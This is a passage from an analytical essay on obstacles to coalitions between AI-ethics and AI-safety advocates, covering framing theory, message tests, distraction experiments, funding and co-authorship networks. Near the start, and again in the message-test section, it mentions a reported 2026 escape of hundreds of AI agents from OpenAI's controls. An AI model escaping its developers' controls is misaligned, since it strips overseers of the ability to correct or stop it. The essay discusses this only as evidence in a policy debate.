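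The origins of a belief don't show that it is false, so the ideological charge doesn't refute the argument about control. But extinction talk could serve companies even if the risk is real. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge this. This seems like a small concession, since it wouldn't require anyone to give up a belief about AI.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous agents they can't control. Safety researchers generally expected this to happen eventually if the technology kept developing, while ethics researchers thought the chance was negligible for the foreseeable future. If the ethics researchers are right, focusing on extinction is at best a waste, but if the safety researchers are right, neglecting it is reckless. This difference partly explains why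 each camp suspects the other of arguing in bad faith.

A disagreement of this kind can shrink as evidence comes in. Benford and Snow call a frame empirically credible when activists can point to events that seem to support it. Safety advocates had few such events in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 they could point to the hundreds of agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls. By September, even Fight for the Future, which had long criticized the industry's present conduct, was urging the public to take the danger seriously. The escape made it much harder to dismiss loss of control as fantasy, though it did not show that extinction is likely.

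Even if the two camps agreed on the odds of catastrophe, they would still differ in other ways. According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety camp mostly reasons in utilitarian terms, counting the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. The ethics camp gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The camps also disagree about how much choice developers have. Ethics researchers believe that companies could behave better and should be held accountable when they don't, which leads naturally to liability. The safety camp is more inclined to see developers as caught in a race that none of them can stop alone, which leads naturally to limits that bind every company at once.

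This map shows which arguments people make but not how common each one is. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references because the subject was sensitive, so readers can't trace every complaint to its source. The map also covers mainly researchers. A teachers' union may never have heard of the dispute over ideology and wouldn't need to settle it before joining a campaign.

### Whether allies need the same frame

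Historical cases seem to conflict on whether groups need to change their arguments to form a coalition. McCammon and Campbell (2002) found that the suffragists allied with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union after changing their arguments, but the pure-food campaigners Haydu studied worked together while keeping their different reasons.

The suffrage and pure-food cases are less opposed than they look. Suffragists needed an argument for the vote that temperance women could accept, but they did not have to take up alcohol as a cause. An appeal to women's special knowledge did not challenge temperance women's belief in separate roles for the sexes. Pure-food campaigners had different reasons for their campaign, but apparently none that insulted their allies. In both cases the partners wanted the same thing. This suggests that allies do not need to agree on the diagnosis if they share a remedy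 and neither side's case depends on the other being foolish or corrupt. Two cases cannot establish this, but it fits the quarrel of 2023, in which the remedies partly overlapped and the diagnoses came with accusations.

Some alliances develop a common frame. According to a summary in *Soc 924*, a university reading list on framing, Hank Johnston (1991) found that Catholics and Marxists in the Catalan opposition to Franco united as their frames converged on a "master frame". A master frame is an account broad enough for several movements to use, such as one built on rights. In the late 1980s, West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, environmental, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. Gerhards and Rucht (1992) studied that campaign and proposed that a frame covering more problems will appeal to more groups, provided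 the problems plausibly belong together.

For AI, the obvious candidate for a shared description of the problem is that a few companies have too much power and answer to nobody. This fits the concerns of a parent who blames a chatbot for harming a child, a worker who has lost a job, and a researcher who fears that a company will lose control of its models. It fits less well with the views of an advocate who thinks the technical problem would be just as dangerous if a careful government laboratory were developing the models.

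A broad frame has drawbacks. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* describes a varied movement that sought a minimal consensus to support joint protest, and the consensus was inevitably moderate. A coalition of AI advocates might likewise agree on "human control", which would commit nobody to a halt in development or a ban on facial recognition. Groups that widen their frames to include a new partner's concerns can also provoke their own members. Benford and Snow cite studies in which this led to quarrels about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. For these reasons, the partners usually negotiate a coalition's frame. Croteau and Hicks (2003), whose work Hardnack discusses, argue that it has to fit both each organization's own frame and the views of individual members.

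Research on frames, like research on coalitions, tends to focus on successes. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, complains that scholars start with a successful mobilization, work back to what the activists had been saying, and assume that the words caused the success. The suffragists may have changed their arguments because they had already decided to seek temperance women as allies. If so, the new arguments were as much a sign of the alliance as a cause of it.

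### What message tests show about the public

Advocates who disagree about how to describe the problem sometimes hope that the public will settle the matter by responding to one message more than another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages picked at random and asked for the most and the least compelling.

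Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also scored more evenly than those on any other theme, so their success did not depend on a single phrase. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk lowest on average.

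The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. In the detailed findings, the theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because respondents had to choose among messages, the method measured which ones they preferred, not how persuasive each one was. The message in last place might still persuade many people who heard it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that respondents picked its other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

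Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality, a central concern of AI ethics researchers, so the results don't simply favor present harms over catastrophe. Discrimination was not among the six themes. Messages about the concerns of unions and parents' groups clearly did best. On this evidence, a catastrophic-risk group has more reason to court those organizations than academics.

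In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried that their child might make friends with an AI, and 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with one.

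Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about jobs or relationships. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but together with the message test they suggest that many people believe in the danger without feeling moved to act on it. The same may be true of jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

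Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk made a weak showing because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these mechanisms. The nuclear disarmament movement is an obvious counterexample, since it mobilized great numbers of people against the threat of annihilation. Trippenbach's team answers that in the 1980s many people still remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. If they are right, warnings about loss of control may have become more effective since the agents' escape in July 2026, nine months after the test.

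The sponsors had an interest in the outcome. Two Seismic employees wrote the paper with staff from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They consider the extinction risk real, count themselves among the AI safety community and want public pressure for rules to reduce AI's risks. An organization that plans campaigns has reason to find that the right message can move people. But the result is somewhat more believable because it was unwelcome to much of their own community, which had centered its appeals on extinction.

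In Benford's terms, the paper takes a position in a dispute over presentation. It keeps the catastrophic-risk diagnosis and recommends talking about jobs and children because those subjects will create demand for regulation. A catastrophic-risk group could follow this advice without allies, for example by running its own advertisements about chatbots and teenagers. Established child-safety groups might then see it as a rival instead of a partner. They might also doubt that a group which talks about children in order to reduce the risk of extinction would stand by them when a bill came to a vote.

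The suffragists' example suggests that changing an argument can help bring about an alliance, so the same messages could serve a coalition if present-harm groups helped write them. But organizations have far more to settle before they can work together than a survey respondent does before signing two petitions, because they have members to answer to, funds to protect and a history with the other side.

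## Competition for money and attention

Advocates who agree on a problem and its remedy may still compete for money, staff, press coverage and legislators' time. Every organization needs these, and a group that gains more of them may leave less for others. This competition could keep present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates from forming coalitions even where their arguments are compatible.

### Why groups with similar aims become rivals

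In *Social Movement Industries*, Zald and McCarthy (1979) compared organizations with similar goals to firms that sell similar products. Their shared goals give such organizations a reason to help each other, but they also compete for the limited money and time of the same sympathizers.

Zald and McCarthy expected the rivalry to worsen as money ran short. Their example is the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, and its legal defense fund, which had separated in 1957 under pressure from the tax authorities. For the next 22 years few donors knew about the split, and money meant for one often went to the other. The quarrel turned bitter in the late 1970s, when funds for civil rights work were shrinking, and the NAACP decided to try to stop the fund from using its initials in appeals.

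When funding is growing, a group can take up another group's issues without open conflict. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union, which had concentrated on First Amendment cases, took up the Vietnam War, women's rights and abortion. It gained tens of thousands of members and began to compete for donors with antiwar and women's groups, yet little open conflict followed. But when the union later defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, many people who had joined for its newer causes let their memberships lapse.

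When a catastrophic-risk group starts to campaign about chatbots and children, established child-safety groups will probably mind less if donations for AI work are rising. The catastrophic-risk group may also lose supporters who joined for the sake of children when it asks for a halt to AI development.

Competition is milder among groups that ask little of their members, because people can belong to several at once. About 30% of the members of Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. Zald and McCarthy reasoned that leaders who know about such overlaps will take care to cooperate in public, while still presenting their own organization as different. Groups that demand heavy commitment compete harder, because each person who joins one is lost to the others. Competition in most AI advocacy is probably of the milder kind, since a parent can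 easily sign petitions from both Fairplay and ControlAI.

Rivals can also reduce friction by doing different jobs. During the Freedom Rides against segregation in the South, the Congress of Racial Equality supplied riders and the NAACP strained its budget to defend those arrested. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, which examined protest organizations in the peace, women's and environmental movements, found that competition led groups to specialize in tactics and goals. Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, argued that specialization also helped to produce a shared identity among gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender groups in Chicago. Advocates on AI already have different skills. Some sue companies, some test models and some can call a strike.

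### Why scarcity can help or hinder a coalition

Van Dyke and Amos cite some studies in which scarcity encouraged coalitions and others in which it prevented them. Much of the disagreement can be explained by who is short of money. Hardship among the people a movement represents can bring groups together, as it did in Argentina, where political and economic crises led some women's organizations to set aside their differences. But when an organization is itself short of money, it tends to focus on its own needs and spend what it has on survival.

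Job losses from AI could push unions toward new allies, but a fall in donations would leave unions and their partners with nobody to send to joint meetings. Catastrophic-risk groups are vulnerable to such a fall because, as Stan reports, their next wave of funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings.

Coalitions can also strain their members' resources and increase competition between them. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of American peace groups that lobbied together in the 1980s (Hathaway and Meyer 1993) as evidence. One likely reason for the increased competition is that a joint campaign makes it harder for donors to see what each partner contributed. If four organizations file one lawsuit, each will want its supporters to know that it did some of the work.

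Lobbyists face a similar choice when a competitor offers an alliance. *Interest group competition and coalition formation*, which tests its argument using interviews about six issues before the US Congress from 1999 to 2002, describes a tradeoff in which a lobbyist who joins a competitor gains resources and avoids a draining fight, but must still represent the group's members and please legislators. The paper also reports that members have limited power to constrain these decisions. The leaders of a union or a research institute may therefore have more room to form an alliance than their members' opinions suggest.

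### What the distraction argument claims

The best-known complaint about competition between the two groups concerns attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention.

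Critics often run several claims together under the word "distraction". Talk of extinction could do damage in at least four ways:

- People who hear about extinction might worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. An experiment can test this.
- Journalists might write about extinction in place of present harms. Testing this requires counts of stories over time.
- Donors might give less to work on present harms than they otherwise would. Grant records help here, but they do not show what donors would have done.
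- Lawmakers might spend hearings and votes on catastrophic risk that they would otherwise have spent on present harms. The evidence would be in legislative calendars and in the bills that failed for lack of time.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the public might stay as worried as ever about biased hiring software while a committee spends its whole session on frontier models.

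Attention to extinction need not come at the expense of present harms. It could displace subjects that have nothing to do with AI, or lead people to take all of AI's dangers more seriously. Some critics hold that extinction talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid development then made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but critics would still have to show that talk of extinction gave those executives their prominence.

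### Whether talk of extinction reduces public concern

The best evidence is on the claim about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

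Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely or able AI was to cause each problem. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

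Headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. This table gives their effect on those ratings compared with reading nothing:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
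|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

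Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the first result in the table is clearly different from zero, and it is evidence against distraction.

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception, the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly misses the threshold. This fall may have been chance, since it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, but it is a reason to read the paper's title with some care. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

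In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. These results offer some reassurance to advocates on present harms who fear that the public has forgotten about bias and jobs.

However, the study compared people who read headlines with people who read none, so it didn't test the effect of coverage in which a story on extinction may displace one on biased hiring software. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a foundation can't give every applicant the same grant and a legislature can't hold every hearing. Reading five headlines is also quite different from living through a year of coverage.

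The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about funders or lawmakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open whether the two concerns compete for funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

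### Press coverage and legislative time

There is much less evidence about the press. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines, note that alarming coverage of AI often discusses extinction. This shows that newspapers covered extinction, but not what other coverage, if any, it replaced.

Online activity is a rough measure of attention. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the wave of stories about AI extinction risk in spring 2023 than in the months after ChatGPT's release, although searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were lower. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all prominent critics of the industry or its claims, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the same time. Perhaps reporters who covered the warnings wanted someone to dispute them. But interest in AI was growing generally, so these critics might have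 gained even more attention without the talk of extinction.

Governments also continued to address present harms in 2023. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini, who had just warned that legislative attention was being diverted, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy technology and election interference.

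The clearest example on the other side is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to catastrophe and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. Even if that explanation is unconvincing, it is unclear how much attention the summit drew away from these problems, since the alternative may have been no summit.

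AI ethics also started from a strong position. Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it has been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include long sections on ethics. But such sections commit a government to little. A better way to test the distraction argument would be to follow particular bills on present harms and see whether they stalled because legislators had turned to frontier models.

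Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He thought the argument was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy, where each camp had often benefited from the other's efforts though they were reluctant to work together. If he is right, the two camps can help each other without forming a coalition.

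Some catastrophic-risk advocates have the opposite worry, that attempts to fix one harm at a time draw talent and money away from efforts to halt development. They also argue that the association with AI ethics has made "safety" a suspect word in the Trump administration. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis concerns only whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, so their findings do not settle this complaint.

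### Who pays for each group

Funding for work on catastrophic risk has always come from a fairly small group. Campos and Schiff trace the field's beginnings to a few private donors and describe its close ties to major philanthropists ever since. Peter Thiel, for instance, was MIRI's lead donor when Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind's founders, and he became the company's first investor. Today's sums are far larger, including a $36 million grant to Redwood Research from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and $40 million from Anthropic for Public First Action.

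AI ethics organizations have relied more on long-established foundations, above all Ford and MacArthur. These are some of the two foundations' grants before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023:

| Foundation | Recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford | Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
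| MacArthur | AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

The yearly amount rose in each case, most for the Algorithmic Justice League, whose Ford grant went from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms, but they did not say over what period.

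These figures count against the claim that talk of extinction had cut off funding for work on present harms by the end of 2023, but they can't settle it. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a change of priorities might not show up until later, and the grants might have grown even faster without talk of extinction. Figures from three small organizations are also weak evidence about a field that includes unions, which are funded mainly by dues.

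The three 2023 grants in the table total $2.78 million, about a thirteenth of the single grant to Redwood. The comparison is rough because the grants are from different years and pay for different kinds of work, but it helps explain why an ethics researcher might see the other camp as rich.

The main institutional funders named here do not overlap. Ford and MacArthur fund work on present harms, while Coefficient Giving and Anthropic fund work on catastrophic risk. Individual donors are harder to sort. One example is the OpenAI employee who became the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance. Money that Coefficient Giving spends on AI control research would probably not otherwise have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League, so direct competition for grants is a weak explanation of the hostility between the two camps.

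Separate donors can also cause conflict between groups. Zald and McCarthy predicted that publicly known grants from institutions would increase such conflict, partly because groups that can't get the money attack the legitimacy of those that can. They based this on a study of tenants' organizations in New York City, where new institutional funding produced a wider range of groups and more competition. Complaints about the AI industry's money may partly come from this kind of rivalry. The complaints may also be correct, because a group that depends on wealth from AI companies has a conflict of interest when it proposes rules for those companies.

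When the two groups of AI advocates have separate donors, they also lack a shared funder that could tell them to work together and threaten to withhold money if they refuse. According to Zald and McCarthy, funders encourage conflict when they pick a single winner among rival proposals, and cooperation when they offer grants to coalitions. The Ford Foundation financed one such coalition, the Southwest Council of La Raza, which was meant to unite Mexican American organizations in several states. Donors who want the two groups to cooperate could pay for a joint project and let the partners decide how to run it.

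### What the poorer partner risks

If the money for a joint project came only from catastrophic-risk donors, the other partners would have to consider what they might give up. The Ogoni of Nigeria, whom Bob studied, played down their main goals to win international allies. A group under this kind of pressure can look at what potential allies already support and adjust its appeal before it asks for help, without anyone ordering it to.

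The Ogoni also had reasons to accept the bargain. Their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, knew how to deal with the media. Other peoples in the area had similar grievances but failed to attract international partners, largely because they lacked such a leader. A group that refuses to adapt may keep its program intact but get no help carrying it out.

To show that a civil rights group had given way to such pressure, a researcher would need to compare its work before and after a grant from a catastrophic-risk donor and find out who proposed any change. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The OpenAI employee's gift to Guardrails Alliance does not show that anyone gave way to pressure, because a donation alone does not reveal what the donor asked for.

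Some present-harm groups are much better protected than the Ogoni were. A union funded by dues can turn down a grant, and its members can vote out leaders who neglect jobs and pay. A small research institute that gets half its budget from one funder has far less freedom. It could suffer even if the funder never interfered. Van Dyke and Amos point out that a coalition can fall into conflict merely because a rich partner seems to control it, and colleagues who already distrust effective altruism might stop trusting the institute's work.

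So far, the best-documented pressure on AI advocates to change what they talk about falls on the richer groups, such as the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues to talk about jobs and children. The Ogoni adapted to organizations that had the influence they lacked. Similarly, catastrophic-risk groups have money but need public support, which unions and child-safety groups can offer. These poorer partners could use that bargaining power to ask for long-term grants that leave them free to oppose a bill the donor favors.

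## Personal ties and organizations that work on both concerns

A union and a catastrophic-risk group may each have something the other needs but never make a deal, because neither knows whom to contact or whether to trust what it is told. A broker can solve this. Van Dyke and Amos write that the importance of brokers in forming coalitions "cannot be overstated."

### How brokers ended a feud in New York

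In *Labor and the Environmental Movement*, Obach describes two enemies in Fulton County, a rural part of New York State where leather tanneries had polluted the land and the river. Sandy Fonda led the Rainbow Alliance, a local environmental group, and Bill Towne was a district manager for UNITE, the garment and textile workers' union. In the 1980s the tanneries warned that cleanup costs would ruin them, and the union took their side. When business groups and the union held a press conference on the cost of cleaner water, Towne slammed the door in Fonda's face.

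Fonda and Towne both knew people in a statewide network of unions and environmental groups. These acquaintances told Fonda that Towne did good work on social justice, and Towne that Fonda was a real progressive. The two refused to meet at first, but in 1989 they agreed to speak at one of the network's workshops, where each took hard questions from the other's side. A year later both happened to join the board of the local community college and found that they agreed about its funding.

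The union and the Rainbow Alliance then campaigned together against the North American Free Trade Agreement. In the mid-1990s the state proposed a stricter standard for the river, and the tanneries again predicted job losses. This time the union backed the environmentalists. At a public hearing, Towne read out the industry's statements from ten years earlier, when it had privately planned to accept the standard later.

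Acquaintances vouched for Fonda and Towne to each other, which is often the first thing a broker does. Towne himself later passed workers' reports of environmental violations from the union to the Rainbow Alliance, whose members gave the union technical advice in return.

According to Obach, brokers also describe issues in terms that make sense to both sides and look for issues that affect both. For example, the chemicals that the Rainbow Alliance wanted to keep out of the river were the ones that tannery workers handled every day. In AI policy, a broker might explain whistleblower protections to a union as job security and to a catastrophic-risk group as a source of early warnings.

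Finally, brokers calm quarrels, because people who know each other well can often guess what will offend a partner and deal with it early. Without regular contact, small failures add up. A coalition between activists in Northern Ireland and their American supporters in the 1960s collapsed partly because the Americans sometimes learned of their partners' protests from the newspaper.

Brokers were not the only cause of the alliance in Fulton County. Towne had doubted the employers' more extreme claims even in the 1980s, and by the 1990s his members no longer believed them. The two leaders also ended up on the same board by chance. Still, the alliance held under some pressure. When employers asked Towne to persuade the environmentalists to drop their lawsuits, he refused. His refusal comes close to the fourth level of cooperation, giving up a deal for a partner's sake, although Obach does not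 say whether the employers offered anything in return.

### The contacts behind Win Without War

Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer studied Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq, in a 2010 chapter of *Strategic Alliances*. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Corrigall-Brown and Meyer found that past collaborations between organizations and the personal connections of five key activists explained which groups joined.

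David Cortright, who helped create the coalition, had led SANE, then the largest American peace organization, for ten years. The Nation's *Mainstreaming the Antiwar Movement?* reports that he and several colleagues wanted something more mainstream than the rally held in Washington on October 26, 2002. A small revolutionary party dominated the group behind that rally, and speakers demanded both peace and the destruction of capitalism. Meanwhile, an actor and a film director in Hollywood were emailing friends to collect signatures against the war, and those friends emailed others. Cortright's circle and the Hollywood effort merged in November.

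Win Without War announced its founding members on December 11, less than seven weeks after the rally. They included the NAACP, the National Organization for Women, the Sierra Club and the National Council of Churches, which indirectly represented 50 million churchgoers, according to Salon (2002). Strangers probably could not have assembled such a list so quickly. MERIP (2003), a publisher of Middle East research, reported that Cortright was also a key figure in a second large antiwar coalition, United for Peace and Justice.

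The members agreed that United Nations inspectors should have time to do their work in Iraq. Some were pacifists, but most were not and left open whether they would support a UN-authorized war. The groups came together through good contacts but did not resolve that difference. No unions had joined at the launch, though talks with them had begun.

Corrigall-Brown and Meyer's finding explains who joined the coalition, but not whether it would have existed without the five activists. Many organizations already wanted a respectable way to oppose the approaching war. Activists also tend to befriend people who share their views, so a study of who knew whom may partly measure shared beliefs.

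Coalitions draw on existing ties but can also weaken them. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* examined the split between United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, which weakened ties between the former partners. A failed alliance between the two groups of AI advocates could likewise make it harder for them to try again.

Ties can also outlast the protests that made a coalition visible. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, disputes Heaney and Rojas's account of the antiwar movement's collapse, arguing that activists had moved from the streets into lobbying and elections. He recalls that the Obama White House phoned him in December 2011 to thank the movement for helping end the occupation. As a founder he has reason to see success, but his point is fair, because a count of demonstrations would miss partners who now meet in congressional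 offices.

### Why ten years of contact were not enough in Wisconsin

In the 1980s, national labor and environmental leaders helped set up state networks to resist the Reagan administration's attack on regulation. Obach (1999) studied one of these networks, a ten-year coalition in Wisconsin, in *The Wisconsin Labor-Environmental Network*. Personal contact through their work together led the member organizations to support causes on which they had previously taken no position.

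The network still collapsed when union support dwindled and old differences resurfaced, and poor communication contributed. These causes probably made each other worse, since a network without staff has nobody to arrange meetings where members could settle disputes. But the order of events is uncertain, and unions may have cut their support because they had already begun to find the alliance less useful.

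Other coalitions have relied on rules to prevent quarrels. Van Dyke and Amos cite an alliance of labor and community groups that lasted partly because the community groups let the unions speak for workers. In an interfaith coalition, ordinary supporters regularly questioned their representatives. AI advocates could copy both practices, for example by letting child-safety groups decide what counts as adequate protection for children.

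### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked for brokers among AI researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. Their main network links two authors if they wrote a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

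Roytburg and Miller then calculated homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1%. When they removed the 100 authors with the most connections, it rose to 85.8%, and when they removed the top 400, it reached 90.7%. The best-connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the links between fields.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The 5% of authors with the most connections appeared on 88.1% of these chains. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the links between the fields to 5% of *papers*, but in the detailed results they count authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

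A few prolific people hold most research networks together, though. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, not from the division between safety and ethics.

The share of researchers who can reach each other at all is better evidence of a division. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five links, slightly less than the share of safety–ethics pairs. By seven links, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

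### How keyword sorting affects the result

Roytburg and Miller classified papers by counting keywords, using 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers.

Several keywords fit both fields. "Explainability" counts toward safety, although ethics researchers have long studied how to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Many catastrophic-risk researchers work on "AI governance", which counts toward ethics. On a test set, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but they still assigned the remaining papers to a field by keywords alone. The model agreed with human judges more than 90%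 of the time.

Random mistakes of this kind would make the fields look less separate than they are, because some colleagues from the same field would be labeled as belonging to different ones. But the method also makes the fields look more separate, because co-authors share at least one paper and therefore some of the words that determine their labels. If a fairness specialist joins a safety team to write about jailbreaking, that paper makes the specialist look more like a safety researcher, so the collaboration looks less like a link between fields.

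Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have changed the label of at least one of them. Any link counted between the two fields must therefore involve someone with some record in both. In the network, 51% of authors had a mixed label. Some of them are probably specialists who used an ambiguous keyword, but others could be the brokers that a coalition needs. The 83.1% figure is thus a rough sign of separation and doesn't measure how many potential brokers exist.

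### How often one field engages with the other

Two researchers can discuss each other's ideas without writing together, which is what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set out to measure in their 3,555 papers. They used two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement runs from never mentioning the other field to making it the paper's central topic. Integration runs from staying within one field to building a framework that serves both. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four modes:

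| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers they could score as disengagement (19 had no full text online). They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but the scores show only that a paper did not discuss it. A researcher measuring errors in facial recognition, for example, may have no reason to mention extinction.

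Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two (2.14% against 1.19%). These differences fit the history of grievances on the ethics side, though the numbers are small.

Bridging and confrontational papers both often discussed whose values an AI system should follow. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. A broker would probably do better to start with a question about values or oversight than with a technical one. Oversight drew more interest from the safety side, though, where 13 of the 38 bridging papers discussed the need for public authorities with knowledge and enforcement powers, compared with only one of the 21 from the ethics side.

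GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked its scores by scoring 272 papers themselves and calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were not independent of the model's.

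The check also included only 100 papers from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified two in every hundred papers in that group, about 67 would be in the wrong category, which is more than it classed as bridging. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is therefore reliable, but the exact sizes of the three small groups are uncertain.

### Why researchers are a poor proxy for campaigners

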